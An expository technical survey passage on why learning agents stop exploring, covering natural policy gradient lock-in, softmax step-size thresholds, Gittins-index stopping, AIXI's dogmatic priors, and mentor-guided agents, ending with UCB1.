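The proof of permanent lock-in uses a simpler problem, in which the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. A single number θ sets the policy, and the better arm has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Under natural policy gradient, θ changes by

- α · (1 − b)/p after a pull of the better arm
- α · b/(1 − p) after a pull of the worse arm.

If b is negative, a pull of the worse arm lowers θ and so makes another pull of the worse arm more likely. Chung and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, for any fixed b < 0 and any fixed step size, there is a positive probability that the policy picks the worse arm in every round for ever. If θ starts at θ₀ ≤ 0, this probability is at least

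(1 − e^(θ₀)) · (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

With θ₀ = −1, α = 1 and b = −1, the bound is (1 − e⁻¹) · (1 − e⁻²) = 0.632 × 0.865, or about 0.55.

The exact value comes from following the updates. At θ = −1, the worse arm has probability 0.731. If the policy picks it, θ falls by 1/0.731 to −2.37, and the worse arm's probability rises to 0.914. Further picks raise it to 0.970, 0.989 and 0.996. The chance that the policy never picks anything else is the product

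0.731 × 0.914 × 0.970 × 0.989 × 0.996 × … ≈ 0.64

The remaining factors approach 1 so quickly that they hardly change the result.

The average update still favours the better arm in every round. Weighting the two possible changes in θ by their probabilities gives α · (1 − b) + α · b = α, so θ rises by 1 a round on average. Very rare, very large steps produce this average. After five picks of the worse arm, the better arm has a probability of 0.0015, and a single pull of it would raise θ by more than 1,300, but in 64 per cent of runs that pull never happens.

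In simulations of this problem with b = −1, Chung and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the worse arm in 5 per cent of runs at the smallest step size, 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest. Larger steps also made the policy settle on a single arm sooner, so a designer who chose the step size that settled fastest would pick the one that failed most often.

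Any baseline between 0 and 1 solves this problem, because pulling either arm then raises θ. Chung and colleagues also show that the policy has a positive probability of converging to the worse arm if the baseline is more than 1 below the lowest-variance baseline, which is 1 − p here. If the baseline is less than 1 above or below that value, the policy converges to the better arm in probability, meaning that the chance that it is far from that arm shrinks to zero over time. If the baseline is 1 or more above, the proof guarantees only that θ eventually exceeds any given level, and θ could fall again afterwards.

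They trace the failure to on-policy sampling, where a bad update leads to worse samples, which lead to more bad updates. They prove that sampling every action often enough restores convergence. They also find that, in tasks where each trial is a sequence of actions, performance differs significantly between two sets of baselines with equal variance.

### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues generalised this analysis with a quantity they call the committal rate. If an algorithm sampled the same action a in every round, and the combined probability of all other actions shrank like 1/t^κ as a result, the committal rate for a would be κ.

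The table makes this comparison for the problem above, again with θ₀ = −1, α = 1 and b = −1. It shows the policy's probability of choosing the better arm after consecutive pulls of the worse one.

| Pulls of the worse arm so far | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.078 |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0098 |

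Under the ordinary update, the probability falls roughly as 1/t, so the committal rate is 1. Under the natural update, it falls exponentially, which is faster than any power of t, so the rate is infinite.

The policy can pick the worse arm for ever with positive probability only if the better arm's probabilities along that path have a finite sum. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, while the sum of 1/t^κ is finite for any κ above 1, so the policy can get stuck this way only if the rate is above 1. In the example, the chance that the ordinary update never samples the better arm is about 2 per cent over 100 rounds and 0.2 per cent over 1,000, and it continues towards zero. For the natural update, that chance levels off at 64 per cent.

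Mei and colleagues prove that, with positive rewards and no baseline, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of converging to any action, including the worst. Another method, which divides the gradient by its length, fails in the same way. Both methods converge exponentially fast when the learner knows the exact rewards, but the property behind that speed makes them unreliable when they learn from their own samples.

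This is a general trade-off. Mei and colleagues prove that a learner without outside information has one of two outcomes:

- It converges to the best policy with probability 1, but its shortfall shrinks no faster than order 1/t.
- Its shortfall can shrink faster than 1/t, but with positive probability it never reaches the best policy.

The reason is that the data may look the same whether or not the learner has chosen the best arm. A learner that has received 0.7 from the same arm in every round has no data showing whether the other arm pays 0.4 or 1. If it commits to its arm faster than 1/t when the other arm pays 0.4, it will do the same when the other arm pays 1. Outside information would remove the conflict, as the baseline between 0.7 and 1 does for the three arms above.

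The theorems assume that an action gives the same reward every time it is taken. Mei and colleagues call this a significant limitation and leave open which conclusions hold when rewards are random. The assumption makes the failures more striking, since the policy can settle on a worse action without ever receiving a misleading reward. The guarantees for slower methods are less secure, because a policy that is safe with exact rewards might not be safe with noisy ones.

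Mei and colleagues also use the committal rate to explain why practical algorithms are sensitive to their random starting point. They propose training an ensemble of policies, which achieves a near-optimal result with high probability. In the worked example, where one run fails with probability 0.64, the probability that ten independent runs all fail is about 1 per cent. This requires ten times as much training, plus a comparison of the results.

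### Why ordinary softmax policy gradient does not lock in permanently

Later work extended the guarantee for the ordinary update to random rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) covers small constant step sizes, and *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size. The proof uses no baseline or exploration bonus, but it assumes that rewards lie within a fixed range and that no two arms have the same average reward.

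The guarantee rests on the factor 1 − π(a) in the update for the sampled action. As the action's probability approaches 1, the factor approaches zero, so the policy commits more and more slowly. In *Small steps no more*, the proof that the policy cannot sample a single action for ever goes by contradiction:

1. With probability 1, the policy samples an action infinitely often exactly when that action's probabilities, summed over all rounds, are infinite.
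2. Suppose that from some round onwards the policy samples only action i. The probabilities of every other action then have a finite sum.
3. Each time the policy samples i, the score of another action c changes by at most a constant times π(c). These changes have a finite sum, so the score of c stays finite.
4. The score of i changes by at most a constant times 1 − π(i), which is the combined probability of the other actions. These changes also have a finite sum, so the score of i stays finite too.
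5. If every score stays within finite limits, every probability stays above some fixed positive level, and its sum over all rounds is infinite. This contradicts step 2.

The step size affects only the constants in the proof. Under natural policy gradient, step 4 fails because the score of i rises by at least a fixed amount each time and has no finite limit.

With two arms, the policy must therefore sample both infinitely often. The average change in the better arm's score is α · Δ · π(1 − π), where π is that arm's probability and Δ is the gap between the average rewards. This change is always positive, and the policy converges to the better arm. With more arms, the proof needs more steps because the two arms that the policy keeps sampling might both be worse than the best arm.

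The random part of the update also shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* shows that the average squared length of the gradient estimate is at most 4R²(1 − π), where R is the largest possible size of a reward and π is the probability of the likeliest action. With R = 1 and π = 0.99, the bound is 0.04. By contrast, in the two-arm example with natural policy gradient, the variance of the gradient estimate is about 2,700 after five pulls of the worse arm.

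### How long the return can take

Convergence with probability 1 rules out permanent lock-in, but it doesn't limit how long the policy can stay locked in. With a large step size, this can be longer than any realistic run.

For example, suppose the ordinary update starts from equal scores for the arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, with a step size of 10 and no baseline. A failure changes nothing because the reward is 0. The first success raises the chosen arm's score by 5 and lowers the other's by 5, which reduces the other arm's probability from 0.5 to about 0.000045. As in the greedy example, the first success comes from the worse arm with probability 5/11.

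The odds against the better arm are then about 22,000 to 1. Further successes of the worse arm still lengthen them, by about 10 a round on average. In the nth round after the first success, the better arm therefore has a probability of about 1/(22,000 + 10n). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the policy is certain to try the better arm eventually. But the chance that it has not yet done so after n rounds is about

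(22,000 / (22,000 + 10n))^0.1

This figure is 84 per cent after 10,000 rounds and 54 per cent after a million. Overall, about 38 per cent of runs would spend almost all of their first 10,000 rounds on the worse arm. The average waiting time is infinite, even though the wait eventually ends in every run. Expected regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^0.9.

With a step size of 0.1, the first success would reduce the other arm's probability only to about 0.475, and the policy would go on comparing the two. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies a sharp threshold for the step size with two arms, which scales with the gap Δ. Regret grows only logarithmically in every problem if the step size is below this threshold, but can grow as a power of the number of rounds in some problems if it is above. A designer who doesn't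 know the gap therefore cannot tell whether a given step size is below the threshold.

The step size must also shrink as the number of arms K grows. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) derives a special case from the work of Baudry and colleagues. If the step size is above 3 ln 3/(K − 1), regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) on some bandit problem, even though every inferior arm in that problem is worse than the best by at least 0.5. For 34 arms, this limit is about 0.1. The result describes very long runs, and a larger step size may still do well over a shorter one.

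### Picking a winner between two good arms

With many arms, a policy can lock in for the length of the run even when its step size is well below the gap. Lattimore (2026) proves this in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* for a problem where the best arm has an average reward of 1, the runner-up has slightly less, 1 − Δ, and the many others have 0.

At first, the policy puts most of its probability on the poor arms, so its average reward is low. Both good arms have rewards well above this average, so their scores rise. But each score rises in proportion to how often the policy samples that arm, so whichever good arm is ahead tends to extend its lead.

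In the ordinary update, the score of the best arm minus that of the runner-up changes in each round by an average of

α · [π₂Δ + (π₁ − π₂) · S]

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the best arm and the runner-up, and S is how far the policy's current average reward falls short of the best. Suppose Δ = 0.01, S = 0.8, and chance has put the runner-up slightly ahead, with π₁ = 0.09 and π₂ = 0.11. The term in brackets is then 0.0011 − 0.016, or about −0.015. The better arm falls further behind on average, even though it pays more. This can't happen with only two arms, because S is then just π₂Δ, and the whole expression is positive.

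Meanwhile, the poor arms lose their probability. By the time they have almost none left, one of the good arms has nearly all of it. The policy then faces a two-armed problem, but the better arm may start with a probability below 1/T. Lattimore shows that in this case, with probability at least 1/2, the policy keeps that arm's probability below 1/2 for the rest of the run.

The critical step size is on the order of Δ², where Δ is the true difference between the arms. Randomness in the rewards gives one arm or the other an early lead of about √α, where α is the step size, while the true difference contributes an amount proportional to Δ. The feedback then magnifies both at the same rate, so chance decides the winner if √α is much larger than Δ. If Δ is 0.01, this already happens at step sizes well above 0.0001.

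The formal result requires the number of arms to be at least a constant times ln(T/Δ). If the step size is above a constant times Δ² and below another constant divided by the number of arms, expected regret is at least of order TΔ, which is linear in the length of the run. This is consistent with convergence at any constant step size, because the policy does eventually recover when the number of arms is fixed. Lattimore's problem has more arms when the run is longer, so the recovery always comes too late.

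Lattimore proves the result for a continuous-time version of the algorithm, which he believes, but does not prove, closely approximates the ordinary discrete-time one. His simulations of the discrete-time algorithm, with Δ = 0.002 and 40 runs at each of six step sizes, show the same behaviour. Similar simulations with three arms suggest that two good arms and one poor arm are not enough to cause it.

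The loss in this example is also small. With Δ = 0.002, a policy that chose the runner-up in every one of 10,000 rounds would lose only 20 units of reward in total. For many purposes, narrowing to an arm this close to the best would be harmless. The theorem matters more when small losses add up over very long runs, or when the aim is to identify the best arm.

### Where the step-size thresholds now stand

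A sufficiently small step size does prevent the policy from picking a winner by chance. Lattimore proves that if α is at most Δ²/(8 ln(2T²)), regret is at most of order K · ln K · ln T/α. His discrete-time paper gives a similar guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1, on the condition that

α ≤ Δ_min² / (120 · Δ_max · ln(TK))

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm and an inferior one.

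These step sizes can be too small to be useful. Suppose there are 10 arms, the gaps range from 0.1 to 0.5, and the run lasts 10,000 rounds. The condition then limits α to about 0.000014. No score can change by more than α in a round, so none can move by more than about 0.15 in the whole run. The policy would avoid lock-in only because it would hardly learn and would keep choosing almost at random.

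In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove logarithmic regret for any constant step size up to Δ_min/(2K) when rewards and baselines are between 0 and 1. This limit does not depend on the length of the run. In the same example, it is 0.005, about 350 times Lattimore's limit. It also agrees with a conjecture by Baudry and colleagues about how the largest safe step size depends on the number of arms.

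| Problem | Step size | What the proof establishes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed number of arms, no ties | Any constant | Convergence to the best arm with probability 1, with no limit on the time taken | *Small steps no more* |
| Two arms | Below a threshold of order Δ | Logarithmic regret | Baudry and colleagues |
| Two arms | Above that threshold | Regret can grow as a power of T | Baudry and colleagues |
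| Any number of arms | Up to order Δ_min²/(Δ_max · ln(TK)) | Regret of order K · ln K · ln T/α | Lattimore |
| Two good arms and many poor ones (continuous time) | Above order Δ² | Linear regret over the run | Lattimore |
| Any fixed number of arms, one best arm | Up to Δ_min/(2K) | Logarithmic regret, plus a constant that grows exponentially with K | Jia and Ouyang |

The last two rows are consistent, even though Δ_min/(2K) can be much larger than Δ². The constant in Jia and Ouyang's bound contains a factor of (1 + C)^(K−1), where C is slightly more than twice the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest. If K grows with the logarithm of T, as it does in Lattimore's problem, this factor grows as a power of T, and the bound no longer rules out linear regret.

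Even for a modest problem with 10 arms and gaps from 0.1 to 0.5, the constant is about 2 × 10¹². A policy that always chose the worst arm would lose 0.5 a round and take about four trillion rounds to lose that much, so the bound gives no useful limit on regret in shorter runs. Actual regret may be far below this upper limit, but the bound does not rule out practical lock-in over a run of ordinary length.

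Jia and Ouyang also prove convergence with probability 1 at any constant step size in continuous time. They note that this does not imply logarithmic expected regret, because a few rare runs can take so long to recover that they dominate the average. The two-arm example with a step size of 10 is a more extreme case, because its slow runs are not rare.

They also show that even a good baseline cannot always prevent the policy from picking a winner by chance. In the limit where the randomness of each reward is much larger than the differences between arms, the baseline disappears from the equation for the ordinary algorithm, leaving the equation Lattimore studies. No choice of baseline helps in that limit, because the failure Lattimore studies arises from random differences in the early rewards. A baseline can correct the committal updates that Chung and colleagues describe because those arise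 from advantages with a consistently positive average.

Lattimore suggests that increasing the step size over time might work better. The policy needs very small steps only at the beginning, while chance could still put an inferior arm ahead. Once the best arm has a clear lead, much larger steps would be safe. But the learner does not know which arm is best, so it cannot observe that lead and has to infer from theory when to increase the step size.

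## Agents for which stopping is the optimal choice

The greedy rule ignores the value of a trial's information for later rounds, and a softmax policy can quickly come to favour whichever option it happens to sample. An agent that avoids both faults and correctly values every possible experiment can still stop trying the best option, and by its own standards this is not a mistake.

### A seller who experiments optimally

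Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) considers a shop that can charge one of two prices but does not know what share of customers will buy at each. The shop values a dollar of profit now more than a dollar later. It sets prices to maximise its expected discounted profit, taking into account the value of what it will learn from each sale or refusal.

Rothschild proved that the shop eventually settles on one price, and that with positive probability this is the less profitable one. It can't keep switching forever, because it would then learn both profits exactly and drop the lower. It drops a price when the likely gain from another trial no longer covers the profit it expects to lose today, so an unlucky run of refusals can make it drop the better price. Two shops with identical customers may therefore charge different prices indefinitely, although both have experimented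 optimally.

### The Gittins index

The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins introduced in the 1970s, shows exactly when such an agent should stop. Suppose the agent can either try an uncertain arm or take a guaranteed payment in every round. The arm's index is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between taking it from now on and trying the arm once more, with the option to switch to the payment later.

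If the discount factor is γ, a reward t rounds from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward today. The index is then

G = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) · r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the arm's rewards, and τ is the round in which the agent leaves the arm. The agent can choose τ based on the results so far, staying if they are good and leaving if they are bad, so the index is never below the arm's expected reward.

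Gittins proved that choosing the arm with the highest index in every round is optimal if the arms are independent and the discount factor is constant. The rule is not optimal in general for a fixed number of equally weighted rounds. An arm's index depends only on its own record, so it changes only when the agent pulls that arm. If the alternative is a fixed payment, an agent that comes to prefer the payment will therefore always prefer it.

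### Giving up after one failure

For example, an agent might have a discount factor of 0.9 and choose each round between a safe option with a reward of 0.55 and an untried option with a reward of 1 or 0. The agent starts with a uniform prior, so it considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After x successes and y failures, it expects a success rate of (x + 1)/(x + y + 2).

The untried option has an expected reward of only 0.5, so a greedy agent would never try it. But one simple plan is to try it once, keep it after a success and return to the safe option after a failure. A success would raise the expected reward to 2/3. As a discounted average per round, the plan is worth

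0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.598

This is more than 0.55, so the optimal agent tries the option.

If the trial fails, the expected reward falls to 1/3, and the optimal agent stops. Even if the agent would learn the exact success rate after two more trials, continuing would be worth at most 0.546 a round, which is less than 0.55. A real agent would learn less, so continuing is worth no more to it.

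The table gives the index for several records. The values for a discount factor of 0.75 come from Gittins's 1979 table, as *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces it, with the uniform prior counted as one win and one loss. The values for 0.9 come from the same calculation.

| Record of the uncertain option | Expected reward | Index at 0.75 | Index at 0.9 | Choice against a safe 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
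| No trials | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | Try it |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | Stop |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Continue |
| One success, one failure | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | Continue |
| One success, two failures | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | Stop |

If the option's true success rate is 0.8, the first trial fails with probability 0.2. The agent then abandons the option permanently and earns 0.25 less in every later round than it could have. It also abandons the option in some runs that start with a success but have later failures, so this happens in about a quarter of all runs.

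The agent can stop without being overconfident. After one failure, it still assigns a probability of 0.45², or about 20 per cent, to the option being better than the safe one. It stops because it expects to lose more by testing the option further than it would gain from what it learned.

A more patient agent would continue. If it learned the exact success rate after that first failure and then always took the better option, it would expect about 0.58 a round. As the discount factor approaches 1, the reward given up to find out becomes negligible, so more trials are worthwhile. For normally distributed rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that the index of a very patient agent is close to the γ-quantile of its beliefs about the arm. With γ = 0.99, the agent thinks the arm's true average has only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding that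 value. More patient agents wrongly abandon an arm less often, but the probability of doing so stays positive for any constant discount factor below 1.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Game theorists call a similar situation among several decision-makers a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine set out in 1993. Each player acts optimally given its beliefs, which are correct about everything the player observes but can be wrong about what would happen after actions that nobody takes. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would really do.

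For example, a firm earns 1 by staying out of a market. If it entered, it would earn 2 if the established seller tolerated it and lose 1 in a price war. The firm believes entry would lead to a price war with probability 0.8, so it expects −0.4 from entering and stays out. Even if the seller would have tolerated it, the firm never finds out, because everything it sees while staying out is consistent with its belief.

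*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same division between tested and untested beliefs in a single learner, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, updates these probabilities correctly, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it, so researchers study it as an ideal. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may stay wrong.

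### Universal agents that stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), he proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can act optimally in this sense, and his main idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

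*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to the second action never giving a reward, and spreads the other half over the possible steps at which the rewards could start, with earlier steps more likely.

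At the first step, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 a round, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops. If the action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent loses 0.5 in every round from then on.

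### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed that a prior can prevent exploration altogether. They call it the dogmatic prior, because the agent follows an arbitrary policy out of fear of what would happen if it deviated. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy π, a small number ε, and an ordinary prior over all computable environments.
2. Add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but pays 0 for ever after the first deviation.
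3. Give this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and leave ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary prior.
4. While the agent follows π, the two predict the same observations, so no evidence changes their probabilities.
5. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.91 to permanent disaster after any deviation from the policy π, so it expects at most 0.091 from deviating. Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π predicts every third digit correctly, the agent earns an average of 0.33 per digit and never tries anything else, although random guessing would earn 0.5.

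The added environment works much like a decoy. A greedy learner usually settles on a decoy only after unlucky early data, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior is stuck from the start.

The agent's horizon also matters. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts the digits successfully, because it gives no weight to the later rewards that the threat would affect. At the other extreme, Leike and Hutter note that Bayes-optimal behaviour does converge to the best possible in certain environments with a finite number of states, if the agent can always get from any state to any other and looks further and further ahead as it ages. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 treatment of the same prior, accordingly ties the problem to environments in which mistakes can be irreversible.

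Leike and Hutter regard their priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A designer could require the prior to be simple to describe in some reference programming language, but the choice of language would be just as arbitrary. Their theorem proves that some priors prevent all exploration, but not that priors used in practice tend to. Orseau's result covers every fixed prior, but it does not imply that the agent never explores.

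### Agents that learn in the limit

Other agents do have a guarantee of learning in a very wide range of environments. Lattimore and Hutter define two versions of the guarantee, both of which compare the value of the agent's policy with the best value available from its current position:

- Under strong asymptotic optimality, the shortfall shrinks to zero.
- Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average shortfall over time shrinks to zero. The agent may make serious mistakes for ever, but in a vanishing share of rounds.

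"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" proves that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. In the proof, one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking the second action many times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, after that point, a long enough run of the second action unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it observes the same things in both environments and never discovers the reward.

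Weak optimality is possible with a constant discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts on the first environment in a list that fits its observations. At step n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. With natural logarithms, that adds up to roughly 40 exploratory steps in the first 10,000 and 95 in the first million, so exploration never ends but takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long sequence of unfamiliar actions. For one discount function they analyse, under which the agent looks further ahead in proportion to its age, no weakly optimal agent exists.

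Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use Thompson sampling, originally a bandit rule, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent samples an environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the rewards it cares about, and then samples again. The probability it assigns to the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps returning to the policy that is best there. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall relative to the best policy shrinks to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still names Thompson sampling as a way to fix AIXI's lack of exploration.

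Randomness also makes the strong guarantee attainable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. Inq achieves strong optimality as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead.

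All these guarantees take the agent's current position as given. Lattimore and Hutter point out that once an agent walks into a state with no rewards and no exit, it counts as optimal, because no policy could do better there. Regret includes the loss from walking in, so Leike and colleagues must also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes to prove that regret is sublinear.

### The cost of trying everything

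In an ordinary bandit problem, a bad trial costs one round's reward. In the wider class of environments, it can end the agent's ability to act. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal agent must try everything, and that this has fatal consequences if destruction remains possible. The argument goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a situation recurs for ever, but the agent carries out some course of action in it only a finite number of times, say five.
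2. Imagine another environment that is identical until the sixth attempt, and pays the maximum reward for ever after that.
3. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments.
4. In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not strongly optimal there. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment.

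The agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at one of these has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is under 1 per cent and falls towards zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent has no recognisable opportunity left to bring it about. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

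The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The agent must have a guarantee for all computable environments, so it can't rule out in advance that one more attempt will lead to endless reward. The true environment must also satisfy Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, which says that the agent can't obtain close to the maximum reward forever. They add that the theorem's conclusion holds for the existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the second assumption.

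There is dispute over whether it is bad for an agent to lose every means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", arguing that an advanced agent in the real world could reach that state only by losing much of its general ability to act. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never could destroy itself. A machine in a well-protected workplace might be closer to the chess program than to the agent they describe. The theorem also gives no timescale, so it does not show that destruction is likely within any given period.

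Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may stop exploring because it judges further exploration not worth the risk, and they consider this sensible given their result. An agent that won't eat an unfamiliar mushroom may miss a good meal, but eventually eating every kind would be worse.

### Mentors and weaker guarantees

A designer can avoid the theorem by accepting a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor.

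The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible, and that Mentee doesn't plan further and further ahead over time. The mentor need not be good at the task, but it has to avoid disasters, otherwise there would be no point in letting it explore for Mentee. Mentee may never find an option better than anything the mentor tries, and it can still get into danger by acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

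Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The test favoured Mentee, since few real mentors know where every trap is.

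Other proposals limit which actions the agent may explore. One approach, cited in a survey by Cohen and colleagues, allows only actions that will probably let the agent return to its present state. The survey also cites Kosoy's work on environments with a finite number of states, where the agent takes an action only after seeing the mentor take it in the same state. That agent has finite total regret if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. These methods give up the guarantee of learning in every computable environment so that the agent can leave some things untested.

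### When stopping is an error

Stopping is an error if the agent's prior and horizon did not justify it at the time, regardless of how good the abandoned option turns out to be. The agent with the safe 0.55 option was right to stop after one failure, even if the true success rate of the option it abandoned was 0.8. A greedy agent that never tried that option made an error, even if the rate was only 0.2.

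The horizon that matters is that of the people the agent serves, which may differ from the one in its program. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the agent an effective horizon of about ten rounds. Suppose its owner will run it for 10,000 rounds and cares about them all equally. After the first failure, 100 more trials would lose about 22 units of reward on average. They would show fairly reliably whether the option beats 0.55, and using it when it does would gain about 0.03 a round on average, or nearly 300 units over the rest of the run. Stopping after one failure therefore loses the owner far more reward than it saves, even though the agent has maximised the objective its designer gave it.

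An agent with a dogmatic prior also stops for reasons that are valid given its beliefs, so the prior has to be judged separately. The agent's own experience can't show whether the feared disaster is real, so any justification has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the environment works or the results of others who have tried the action. Such evidence easily justifies refusing to test unknown mushrooms, since people have died from eating them, but it usually doesn't justify a shop's refusal to test a slightly different price for one day.

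## What optimism, forced trials and entropy bonuses are proved to achieve

A learner that will run for 10,000 rounds, all equally important, needs a rule that keeps testing options that look inferior. Theorists have worked out the minimum testing such a rule must do and proved how close several remedies for exploration collapse come to it.

### The least testing that can work

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on how often a reliable rule must try an inferior arm. A rule is reliable in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in a given class. For unrelated arms that pay 0 or 1, such a rule must, in the long run, try each inferior arm j on average at least about

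ln T / D(μ_j, μ\*)

times, where

D(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D(p, q) measures how fast results from an arm with average p build evidence against its average being q. For the arms with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, D(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204, so the rule must try the worse arm about 49 ln T times. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 450 trials, which reduce the total reward by about 45. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 113 trials.

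To see why, suppose a rule permanently stops testing arm 2, the worse arm, after 100 trials that average 0.5. An arm that really averages slightly more than 0.6, which would make it the best arm, could have produced the same results with a probability about 0.13 times as large (exp(−0.0204 × 100)). The rule would therefore have a positive probability of permanently dropping the best arm. That mistake adds regret proportional to T, so a reliable rule must keep the probability of making it down to about 1/T. Setting exp(−0.0204n) equal to 1/T gives n = 49 ln T trials.

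A rule that stops testing after any fixed number of trials therefore fails on some problem. The greedy rule often tries the worse arm only once or twice, but it is not reliable in Lai and Robbins's sense, so their bound does not apply to it. The bound also does not apply unchanged when the learner knows how the arms are related, because results from one arm can then replace trials of another.

### Optimism

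An optimistic rule scores each arm by the best value still plausible. The standard version is UCB1, from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). It tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest index:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played so far, and n is the number of times the rule has tried that arm. The second term, the bonus, shrinks as the rule tries the arm and grows slowly while the rule tries other arms.

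The greedy rule gets stuck when, at the start, the better arm gives a reward of 0 and the worse arm gives a reward of 1. The table shows the indices after this start in the least favourable case, where the worse arm gives 1 every time.

| Rounds played | Index of the better arm | Index of the worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
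| 6 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

UCB1 therefore returns to the better arm by round 7 at the latest, whatever the worse arm pays. If the better arm keeps failing and the worse arm keeps succeeding, UCB1 retries the better arm in rounds 16 and 31, and the gaps continue to lengthen as the failures add up. After 20 failures in a row, the next retry might not come until about round 36,000, but an arm that pays 0.6 on average has only about a 1 in 90 million chance of failing 20 times in a row.

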